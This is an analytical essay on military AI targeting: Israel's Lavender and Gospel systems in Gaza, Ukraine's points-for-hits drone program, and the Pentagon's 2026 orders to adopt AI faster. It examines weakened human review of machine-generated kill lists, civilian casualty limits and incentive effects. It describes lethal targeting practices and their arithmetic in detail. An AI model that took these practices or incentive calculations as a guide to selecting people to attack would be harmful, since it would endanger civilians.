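Yossi Sariel, an Israeli intelligence officer, blamed such shortages on the limits of human staff. He wrote *The Human-Machine Team* during a sabbatical at the US National Defense University in Washington in 2019. The English edition came out under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. in 2021. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the second of the +972 investigations, quotes Sariel's phrase for the problem, a "human bottleneck", which applied both to finding new targets and to deciding whether to approve them. Sariel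 wrote that an army could not produce enough targets per day, however many people it gave the job.

His solution was a "target machine" that developers would train on hundreds or thousands of features that known militants share, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with another militant, or often changing phones and addresses. It could then list tens of thousands of people, and a human would still decide whether to attack each one. Sariel also expected software to replace 80 percent of foreign-language analysts within five years.

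Sariel wanted people to keep the final decision, but he counted their decisions as part of the delay. Software can search phone records faster than an analyst without affecting how carefully anyone judges the results. Approval is harder to speed up. Reviewing 30,000 targets at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, and to finish sooner an army has to add reviewers, shorten each review or drop some checks.

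### The reorganization of Unit 8200

Aviv Kochavi, then the army's chief of staff, appointed Sariel to lead Unit 8200 in the summer of 2020, and Sariel took command the following February. The fullest account of what he did there is a Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. Fourteen months into the war, the Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, many of them anonymously.

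Sariel divided much of the intelligence work among what commanders called "AI factories" at a new targeting center on Nevatim airbase. Three people told the Post that the unit cut Arabic-language specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 percent of the unit's staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice the share a decade earlier. Sariel had commanded the unit for less than three of those years, so his predecessors probably began the change.

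Ynetnews, summarizing the investigation, writes that officers who criticized the adoption of AI were dismissed. The Post's wording is more cautious. It doesn't name the officers or report the army's reasons, so they may have lost their positions for objecting or because the unit no longer wanted the kind of work they did. In either case, colleagues who stayed could have concluded that objecting would put their own positions at risk.

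Several officers also worried about what the software missed. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language programs failed to recognize important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the system could not distinguish this from references to the fruit. The Jerusalem Post reports that during the war the unit set out to build its own large language model from spoken Arabic, partly because existing models were trained mostly on the written language. This suggests the earlier tools had not replaced the specialists.

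Two former senior leaders told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded the unit's "culture of warning", which had let even junior analysts take concerns directly to top commanders. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Israel National News' *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the army's chief of staff honored a Unit 8200 warrant officer, perhaps the same analyst, for warning of a large surprise attack. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Major General Roni Numa, whom the army assigned to investigate the failures, also blamed reliance on technology.

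Former commanders have an interest in blaming a successor for the worst intelligence failure in decades, and Sariel declined to answer the Post's questions. He announced his departure in September 2024 and has since founded an AI company that is seeking government contracts, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026). But if the former commanders are right, the unit had already made it harder to raise doubts with its leaders by the time it had to approve targets at wartime speed.

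Senior commanders also had trouble judging the material they received. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but the reports for commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew which it was.

### What Gospel and Lavender produced

According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by their suspected ties to armed groups. Gospel uses intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks to suggest the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. It can also recommend the homes of suspected militants. In one case, the software searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer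 said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

Before the war, a proposed target needed support from at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it before it entered the target bank, the army's store of approved targets. Kochavi told the news site Ynet in 2023 that in some years the army had found only 50 new targets in Gaza, but that its AI-based targeting division produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. That is 730 times the old rate, although he was comparing wartime with some of the slowest years. One of the division's hundreds of officers and soldiers told +972 Magazine that they worked from a checklist, as in a factory, and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

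Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looks for similar patterns in the rest of the population. Developers had to decide who counted as a known member. A source who worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defense workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The software would therefore tend to give higher scores to other people who used their phones the way those employees did.

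### From a score to a strike

Before October 7, the army reserved attacks on people in their own homes for senior militants. It then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. For junior members, the officers who spoke to +972 described the following process in the early weeks:

1. Lavender listed the people whose scores were above the threshold in force that day.
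2. An officer checked that the person was a man, usually by listening to a recording of his voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake.
3. Someone entered the name in a tracking program, such as one called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted an officer when the man seemed to have gone home.
4. Another program estimated how many civilians were in the house. It took the number who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighborhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people.
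5. If the estimate was within the permitted limit, the air force bombed the house, generally with an unguided bomb that could bring down the whole building.

Hours could pass between locating a target and bombing him. One source told +972 Magazine about a man whom the software located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building.

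In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after such a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had been killed. According to the sources, the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. An officer who had approved the wrong man would therefore seldom have found out, and the army could not use the results to correct Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia of the British defense think tank RUSI, likewise found no sign that the army was learning from its strikes, and warned that a model without such feedback will keep repeating its errors.

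### "Bring us more targets"

+972 spoke to six intelligence officers, identified only by letters, who had served in the war and used AI to find people to kill. According to them, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found it was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists. They no longer had to ask why it had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence, and the sources say they were in effect told to treat its output as an order.

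B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and contributed nothing as a human except "a stamp of approval". Officers had checked more carefully at first but stopped after they saw that Lavender was usually right. This resembles automation bias, but the army had also approved the less careful checking.

B. probably spent only 20 seconds on each target because his superiors had decided a junior militant was not worth the effort, rather than because he lacked time. At that speed, an officer could check 50 targets a day in less than 17 minutes. At two minutes each, the same 50 would take an hour and 40 minutes. B. surely had other duties, but on his own numbers the army could have asked for a longer check without stopping the work. Another officer defended the policy of spending little effort on junior militants, saying that in war you accept the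 machine's margin of error and "live with it".

"We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" B. said. "They really shouted at us." On days when too few people scored above the threshold, his colleagues lowered it, and Lavender then marked more people, including police officers and civil defense staff. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

Officers also increased the numbers without instructions. One source noticed that the pace of attacks had dropped and added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord". This made sense to him at the time, but he later thought it was a serious decision for someone of his rank to make alone. His account is some of the best evidence about command climate in the Gaza testimony because he acted on what he believed his superiors wanted, and nobody seems to have objected.

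The demand may have come from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes the exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The account of this closed meeting is secondhand, and it does not show that Netanyahu's impatience reached an officer like B.

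### What a 10 percent error rate means

If Lavender was right about 90 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, it was wrong about 3,700, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. B.'s check could catch an error only if the person was a woman. He said the most common mistake involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, any of whom would pass the check. At that error rate, an officer who approved 50 men a day would have let through about five who were misidentified.

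The 90 percent figure is uncertain. With a sample of 300, chance alone could put the true accuracy anywhere between about 87 and 93 percent, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes. The threshold probably matters more, because a sample of people with high scores is weak evidence of accuracy among those added after officers lowered the threshold. If, hypothetically, Lavender was right about 90 percent of the first 20,000 people and 70 percent of the next 17,000, it would have made 2,000 + 5,100 = 7,100 mistakes.

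Hamas's estimated size also raises doubts. In 2023 +972 reported that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, whereas 90 percent of 37,000 is 33,300. The difference could come from members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also marked, or from a loose definition of membership. B. said that the total rose and fell with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". The sample measured whether Israeli analysts considered people affiliated with Hamas, which is a lower standard than whether the law allowed the army to kill them.

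### The army's account

The army says its AI tools only help officers identify targets. An analyst must examine each target independently and confirm that it is legitimate under the army's directives and international law. An intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer then has to sign off. The army denied having a kill list, and told the Post that such tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

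| | The army | Officers who spoke to +972 |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | A system that rates people and lists them as targets |
| Checking a target | An analyst examines it independently | One officer, about 20 seconds, for junior militants |
| Expected civilian deaths | Staff assess each strike individually | One fixed limit covered all junior militants |

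In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an article for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Elliott (2024) argues that the army's and the officers' accounts overlap more than they seem to. Both describe software that gathers data about people according to criteria set by humans, and a person who approves the result. The army did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, concludes that the army was describing how it designed the tools and how targeting should work, while the officers were describing what they did in October 2023.

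That explanation fits most of the evidence. A directive can require an independent examination while a commander accepts much less. Even the dispute over civilian deaths may be partly about what counts as an individual assessment. Sylvia suggests that with so many strikes, legal advice might have amounted to a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths were within the acceptable number, which the army could call an individual assessment.

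Elliott also estimated how much time lawyers had. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, considered up to 50 lawyers on rotation a close estimate for the command in charge of Gaza, and Elliott guessed that ten might have been reviewing targets at any one time. The review-time formula then gives each target nearly 17 minutes. An army spokesman gave a lower count of 2,687 targets in five days, which would allow about 27 minutes. Elliott found it implausible that so few people could review diligently at this pace. But 17 minutes is 50 times as long as B. spent. It might be enough for a rocket site that the army had already validated, though perhaps not for an occupied apartment block.

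A former US military lawyer named Cox objected in the article's comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, since commanders can apply it themselves. He also said Elliott was only guessing that lawyers had not reviewed the targets adequately. Elliott replied that the army itself relies on legal review to defend its strikes. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes how long anyone looked at a particular file.

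The Washington Post's sources support parts of each account. They said that analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a target from Gospel or Lavender, which suggests that some did serious work. But two of them said that at the start of the war the army reduced its requirement for confirming a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human intelligence to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. This person thought it acceptable in wartime that the army had "cut the work in half" at the beginning, but said the problem was that "then they sometimes cut all the work."

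### Software, civilian limits and demands from above

Sylvia thinks that automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and fatigue probably all contributed to the hurried checks. The limit on civilian casualties contributed at least as much as the hurried checks to the deaths that followed. Two officers told +972 that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. According to Mimran, the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.

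If the army carried out 100 strikes on suspected junior militants with a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, its rules would allow up to 1,500 civilian deaths even if Lavender identified every man correctly. If Lavender got ten wrong, the strikes could also kill those ten men. These figures are maximums, not estimates of how many people died. Perfect software would spare the ten misidentified men and the people living with them, but the army would still permit up to 15 civilian deaths at each of the other 90 houses.

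B. said that after about a week the limit on civilian deaths per strike fell from 15 to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The army later raised the limit again. Lavender presumably changed little during this time, so the difference B. noticed came from the rule. This also shows that an order from commanders can restrain a fast system within days.

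The limit depended on an accurate count of the people in the house. Sylvia sees no reason to doubt the army's estimates, given how closely it watches Gaza. But one of +972's sources said the model was "not connected to reality" and recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to use a similar shortcut, estimating civilian casualties for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of phones in a district by its normal population. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25 percent or less got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. The method missed phones that were switched off and children who had none. The soldiers' detailed objections are more convincing than a general assumption that good surveillance produces good estimates.

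Pressure for destruction also existed apart from Lavender. Half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the army called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Sources who had worked on these targets said the aim was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. One had been told in earlier campaigns to look for towers in which half a floor had some link to the group. The blanket permission for Lavender came more than a week after those five days, so it cannot explain the choice of these targets. The army may, however, have used Gospel to find some of the buildings.

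The order of events also matters for the strikes on homes. According to an interview about the Lavender investigation, archived in the AI Incident Database, the army first decided to expand its target list, then found that people could not do the work for so many targets, and then turned to automation. Still, this expansion would have been hard to carry out without the software, since B. said that Israel did not routinely track junior militants before the war. If commanders had needed to investigate each man by hand, they would have had to choose a much smaller group.

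Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Netanyahu reportedly told Halevi that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Officers still needed a target for each strike, and the software could supply one. This plausibly explains why a government bent on destruction would want a targeting system. The argument is less convincing as a claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, because the army attacked thousands of targets before it relied on Lavender's lists.

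B. defended the software by saying that everyone in his unit had lost people on October 7, and that he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grieving officers might well have chosen worse targets by hand, but they would have chosen far fewer. People also controlled the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, so the software did not keep anger out of the process.

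### Officers who objected

The six officers had many misgivings, but none describes refusing to approve a target or seeing what happened to someone who did. One called the junior militants "garbage targets" because they mattered so little. Another was bothered by the training data. B. said that a strike on a battalion commander in December 2023, which he and his colleagues knew would kill more than 100 civilians, "crosses some red line". D. thought the policy was so permissive that it had "an element of revenge".

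Mimran says that lawyers and commanders, who have more authority, have at times rejected targets that the software proposed and sent them back. In an article that Elliott cites, Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, describe the AI tools as only a very preliminary part of the process. Neither gives a rejection rate, and a few refusals among thousands of approvals would be consistent with either account of the early weeks.

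The officers who approved junior targets had little basis for refusing. They had permission to skip the evidence, and the score gave them no reason to doubt one man more than the next. It is harder to show that they would have been punished for refusing. The reported removals from Unit 8200 took place before the war and concerned the direction of the unit, not individual strikes. No source in the two +972 investigations reports that anyone was threatened for wanting to examine a target longer. The shouting that B. remembered was about the number of targets, and an officer could have met that demand by lowering the threshold, without arguing over any individual target.

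Several objected later by talking to reporters. B. said he agreed to an interview partly because he believed the killing would help Hamas recruit and so endanger Israelis. Another came forward after a strike that missed its target and hit two other families. Very little about the approval process would be public without these accounts, though they came too late to help the people in those houses.

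### Later testimony and its limits

The army kept expanding its use of AI. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarizes a New York Times report from about 18 months into the war, which drew on interviews with nine senior Israeli and American security officials. It describes software that matches blurred faces to names, lists potential targets and analyzes Arabic messages. The sources in the Lavender investigation had said by April 2024 that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

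The documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that the film shows the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Yuval Abraham also wrote both +972 investigations, so some of the 24 may have been sources for those too.

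The army rejected the film's claim that it approved strikes in which it expected hundreds of civilian deaths. Ben Kimon (2026), writing in Hebrew for Ynet, puts the denial in the headline: there is no such thing as 500 dead in one strike. Sources had already told +972 that the army authorized killing roughly 300 civilians in an October 2023 attack on the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal. A paramedic at the scene counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and the search for bodies lasted five days. This is evidence that the strike was very deadly, but it cannot establish how many deaths the army had approved in advance. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reports that the army disputed the film again in December, when The Guardian, which produced it, put it online.

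Zlochin's (2026) Jewish Chronicle article, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, questions whether the witnesses had firsthand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This is the right question to ask of each statement. B. knew how long he spent on a target and what people shouted at him, but he and the others were less able to know why headquarters trusted the sample or whether officers elsewhere worked the same way. Sylvia notes that targeting procedures are believed to have differed between commanders and sectors in Gaza.

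The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. They place the blanket permission about two weeks into the war. Yet one officer, E., said the heavy bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another remembered that the army began tracking everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks in. People in different units may have seen different things, but nobody can safely combine the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the limit of 15 to 20 civilians into a description of a typical day.

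Selection could distort the testimony in more than one direction. GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* reports that Abraham has two types of sources: whistleblowers who want Israelis to know what is happening, and people who speak openly because they think everything in this war is justified. An account of a practice is more believable when both its defenders and its critics give it. The Washington Post's reporting also supports the accounts of the scoring, the reduced checks and the test for male targets, although its anonymous sources may include some of the same people. UN figures, which are independent of all these sources, show that more than half of the dead in the first month, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families. This fits a policy of bombing homes but does not show which targets came from Lavender.

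Legal conclusions depend on the same testimony. In the netzpolitik.org interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis finding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The case for a violation is strong if officers used Lavender as B. says they did, but much weaker if an analyst independently checked every name. Sylvia doubts that outsiders can fully verify the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

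More officers could help settle the question by speaking under their own names, but describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026) reports that Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments over the film *NAZA*. Refusenik is a campaigning site, and its report needs confirmation. If the report is accurate, officers who could correct the film's account have as much reason to stay anonymous as those who would support it.

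## Ukraine's points system for drone units

Ukraine's government presses drone units for results by setting point values for targets, whereas Israeli officers in Gaza said their superiors shouted at them for more targets. Under the Army of Drones Bonus program, also called ePoints, a unit earns points for each Russian soldier, vehicle or weapon it can prove it hit, and spends them on drones and other equipment. Few armed forces have tied rewards so directly to a measure of output.

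### From a hit to a delivery

The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes an April 2026 hit in which a drone from the Spartan Brigade, an assault unit in Ukraine's National Guard, dived at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it at the last moment, threw his hands above his head and began to run, and then the drone's video cut out. A second video, from a surveillance drone, showed him lying motionless. The brigade submitted both videos because each claim needs at least two.

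Units enter their hits in Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. Staff at Brave1, the government agency that devised the competition, then check the footage and assign the points, according to Litnarovych and Frolova in *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System*. The points go into the unit's account, not the pilot's. The unit spends them on Brave1 Market, an online store where it orders products directly from manufacturers. The state handles payment and delivery, according to *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. By November 2026 the store had 1,800 items, and those in stock arrived in about eight days, according to Mukhina (2026) on the news site Euromaidan Press.

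The soldier in the field appeared to be an infantryman, worth 12 points on the last published scale. The state news agency Ukrinform (2026) reports that the National Guard had accumulated 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 per point. The hit therefore earned the brigade points worth about $1,380.

By September 2026, units had ordered over 750,000 items for 51.9 billion hryvnias, according to the Ukrainian news site Irta-Fax (2026). That is about $1,550 an item, or between 13 and 14 points. The Spartan Brigade would have to hit two infantrymen to earn enough points for an average item. But the average includes ground robots, which cost much more than small attack drones, so a single hit by a small drone may well earn enough points to buy another of the same kind.

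### Prices and rankings

The government decides what earns points and keeps the full price list classified. Officials and reporters have disclosed some of it:

| Result | Known price |
|---|---|
| Infantryman killed or gravely wounded | 12 points (2025) |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 points (August 2025); twice an infantryman (April 2026) |
| Soldier captured | Ten times a kill |
| Tank destroyed | 40 points (April 2025); 8 points (August 2025) |
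| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times an ordinary Shahed drone (December 2026) |

The point values for tanks come from Khomenko's *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators* and a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also gave the 25 points for a pilot. If a tank's value has not risen since, one infantryman is now worth more points than a tank.

The ministry also awards points for work other than drone strikes, including reconnaissance, moving supplies and evacuating the wounded. In March 2026 it added snipers and mobile anti-aircraft crews, along with a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, as it announced in *Updated e-Points system*. The latest change, on December 4, was the fivefold reward for downing jet-powered drones, which Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*.

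More than 400 units have ordered equipment with points. By April 2026, 95 percent of drone units had signed up, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). The ministry publicly ranks units by points earned, and in January 2026 it presented awards to the leading units at an event with President Volodymyr Zelensky.

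A high rank is also useful outside the store. On December 1, the news site Ukrainianwall.com (2026) reported that Omega, a National Guard special-purpose unit, had ranked first among more than 500 units in November for shooting down fixed-wing drones, and tenth overall. The article included instructions for enlisting in Omega and donating to it. Unlike the American medal of 2013, the ranking ties a unit's status to how many hits it scores.

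### Whether prices changed what units attack

In September 2025 the government doubled the reward for hitting Russian personnel. Andrii Hrytseniuk, Brave1's chief executive, told the Post that "this shift was dictated by the battlefield itself". Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front because drones were destroying them, and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead.

Officially reported hits on personnel then rose from 18,000 in September (Digital State UA, *Drone Bonus Program*) to 33,000 in December (ArmyInform, 2026, *Record 'ePoints'*) and 35,200 the following April. Shuster (2025) reports in TIME's *War Games* that the program doubled drone units' kill count.

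The full-year figures for 2025 make the effect of the reward less obvious. Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026) gives almost 240,000 hits on personnel for the year. Excluding December, the total is about 207,000 over eleven months, or 18,800 a month. Unless officials counted the monthly and annual totals differently, September was therefore an ordinary month, even though the reward had doubled.

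The increase came later, in the fall. The Post notes that Russian losses tend to spike in fall and winter, when soldiers have less natural cover. But April's total was higher still, so the season cannot explain all of it. Russia was also exposing more infantry, and Ukrainian units had more drones. The points on offer probably contributed, since units short of drones had good reason to pursue them. Monthly totals cannot show by how much, and with 95 percent of drone units in the program, few remain outside it for comparison.

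### What the software does

Most of the AI discussed here works in the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot steers by live video sent over a radio link, which Russian jammers try to cut. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Jamming may lose effectiveness against such drones, as Maksym Savanevskyi explains in an interview with the news site LB.ua (2026). Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The Center for Journalist Investigations (2026) reports that the ministry and Brave1 held a large trial of guidance modules against moving ground targets in September 2026, when crews were already using the technology in combat.

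Terminal guidance physically controls the drone after the pilot has chosen the target, so it is not decision support as Probasco and colleagues use the term. It can still affect judgment. A pilot who keeps the link can steer away if the person on the screen turns out to be surrendering. If the link fails after the pilot has marked the target, the drone continues its attack and the pilot can no longer call it off. The Spartan Brigade's video showed the soldier's reaction only when the drone was almost on top of him.

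Automatic target selection goes further because the software itself finds the target. Ukrainian developers are wary of it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, quotes one of them, Matviyuk, as saying it catches "less than half of the targets, not more" because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final strike to a person because the risk of hitting civilians is too high.

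Matviyuk complains that the software misses real targets, while the companies worry that it may mistake civilians for targets. As with facial recognition, lowering the threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms. The companies also sell to an army that wants hits, and a pilot who can see a camouflaged position has a practical reason to ignore software that misses it. Pilots' distrust may fade as the software improves, much as the American artillery targeter's distrust of Maven did. The interviews are better evidence of what developers think than of what pilots do under fire.

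The program mostly rewards AI indirectly. A strike on an infantryman earns a unit 12 points whether a pilot or a guidance module steered the drone in the final seconds. But if the module gets more drones through jamming, the unit scores more often and can buy more modules. The innovation multiplier could also reward a new use of AI. The ministry's latest change comes closest to rewarding automation directly. The news site DSnews (2026) reports that the extra points for jet-powered drones are meant to encourage units to use fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets. The ministry has announced no bonus for letting software choose which person to attack.

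### The official case

Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov argues that the points system sends equipment to the units that use it best and helps good tactics spread. The deliveries are the strongest evidence for this. By September 2026, manufacturers had delivered almost 40 billion hryvnias' worth of the equipment ordered. The first unit to buy through the new store, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, had its drones at the front six days after ordering, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Units also choose their own equipment, so a crew facing heavy jamming does not have to accept whatever headquarters bought in bulk.

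In September 2026 the ministry acknowledged delays in paying manufacturers under the system, which it blamed partly on the procedures for refinancing the program with European Union loans. According to LB.ua's report on the parliamentary committee (2026), a letter the committee needed to approve one source of funds did not arrive until September 10. The ministry promised to pay for everything already delivered.

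A high score is also an imperfect sign of skill. A unit facing repeated infantry assaults has more to shoot at than an equally good unit in a quiet sector, and it can then exchange its extra points for more drones. The government limits this effect by continuing to supply all units centrally. But UNITED24 Media, a government-run outlet, writes that soldiers always need more drones, even after large shipments, which means few units can ignore the points.

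Fedorov also credits the program with "high-quality data from the battlefield", according to the technology site dev.ua. The ministry uses the results to decide what to buy centrally. Requiring video makes invented hits harder to claim. Officials recorded 819,737 confirmed hits in 2025, or about 94 an hour. If Brave1 had a hypothetical ten reviewers on duty at all times, they could spend a little over six minutes on each hit, or less once rejected claims are included, which is probably enough to confirm that a vehicle burned.

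It is less clear that video can establish who was hit. The Post could not independently verify the Spartan Brigade's footage, and Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, which analyzes the war, told the paper that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the wounded from the dead. The data also overrepresent successes, because units have a reason to upload hits but not misses or mistakes. The points records therefore cannot by themselves show how often a drone fails or a crew attacks the wrong person. The agency that checks the hits also designed the program and promotes it.

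### Points, rivalry and the language of games

Critics worry that units will chase points. In a sense the ministry is counting on this, because offering more points for destroying a jet-powered drone works only if units care about points. The harm would come if the point values didn't match what was needed on the battlefield. A local commander might most need a crew to watch a road all night, while the crew could earn more points by hunting infantry. The ministry has reduced that risk by awarding points for reconnaissance and supply runs and by revising the values often, but it cannot adjust them for every stretch of the front.

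Fedorov presents competition between units as one of the program's successes. Competition could also make a unit slower to pass a target to a neighbor better placed to hit it. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, told the Post that Ukraine was still fixing coordination between its drone brigades and corps. He did not blame the points, and large armies have coordination problems even without a points system.

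The program's language supports the objection that it treats killing as a game. Fedorov himself uses the word "gamification", and Khomenko's article on the launch, also from UNITED24 Media, carried a picture of a burning tank with "+40 points" over it. This does not show that pilots take killing lightly. Without the points system, they would still be fighting an invasion of their own country and watching people die on video.

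Pressure to inflict casualties also comes from leaders above the program. In January 2026 Zelensky put the "optimal level" of Russian losses at about 50,000 a month and said the ministry and the army had the task of guaranteeing it. Crews would therefore know that their leaders wanted casualties even if Brave1 closed its store.

### Refusing a doubtful target

On this front, a doubtful target might be a Ukrainian soldier, a civilian who stayed behind, or a Russian trying to surrender. A pilot who lets such a person go breaks no rule but earns no points for the unit. Because the whole unit shares one account, the pilot's caution also leaves colleagues with fewer points.

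A simple calculation gives an idea of the incentive. Suppose a drone costs $500 and a confirmed hit on an infantryman earns $1,380. If *p* is the chance that the figure on the screen is a Russian soldier and that the strike will earn points, the unit's expected gain in supplies is

*p* × 1,380 − 500 dollars.

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 36 percent, so a crew that cared only about supplies would attack some people it thought were probably not valid targets. Without the points, the same strike would cost the unit $500 in equipment whoever the person was. The $500 is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any punishment for a wrongful strike, which would raise the threshold. Real crews also care about much else, including the law and not killing their own side.

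The points system also rewards capture. A prisoner would earn 120 points, or nearly $14,000, ten times the value of a kill, which gives a unit a strong material reason to accept a surrender. But someone has to collect the prisoner, and a drone crew with no infantry or ground robot nearby may be able to earn only the 12 points for a kill. The soldier whom the Spartan Brigade killed had raised his hands, which the Post describes as panic. He was also running, and the law of war protects people who surrender but not soldiers who merely flee. Two short videos could leave a fair-minded reviewer unsure whether he was surrendering or fleeing.

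Nobody appears to have measured whether the points make crews less willing to reject a target. The government counts confirmed hits, but neither its announcements nor the Post's reporting says how often crews refuse targets. The September 2025 change in point values would allow a fairly good test, because the points for personnel doubled while the crews and their equipment stayed much the same. Researchers could compare how often pilots broke off from people they could not clearly identify in the weeks before and after the change. They would need video from flights that ended without a strike, and units earn no points for submitting it.

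## The Pentagon's 2026 orders to adopt AI faster

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to reward its organizations for adopting AI, whereas Ukraine rewards drone units for hitting the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the policy in a six-page memorandum dated January 9 and in a speech that month at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, addressed the memorandum to its senior leaders, agency directors and the combatant commanders, who run American military operations around the world. Targeting cells work for those commanders, so the memorandum matters partly because it showed the commanders what their superior wanted.

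### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. He meant that it should redesign its work as if today's AI had been available from the start, instead of adding AI to old routines.

The orders set out seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable person. Each project's military users had six months to carry out a first demonstration. The project closest to targeting, Agent Network, develops AI for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Each combatant command had 30 days to pick at least three further projects and appoint an AI Integration Lead. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) would rank these efforts "by speed and impact" and report on them monthly to the deputy secretary.

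Hegseth also tied funding to the use of AI. He ordered the CDAO to create measures of "AI system usage and mission impact", and said the department would rely mainly on those measures to decide which AI tools to fund and which to retire. Exercises that did not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems would face a budget review. Even if a review did not lead to a cut, most commanders planning an exercise would want to avoid the review.

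The orders gave a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. They also required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so a company could no longer rely on its own usage policy to keep its model out of target selection.

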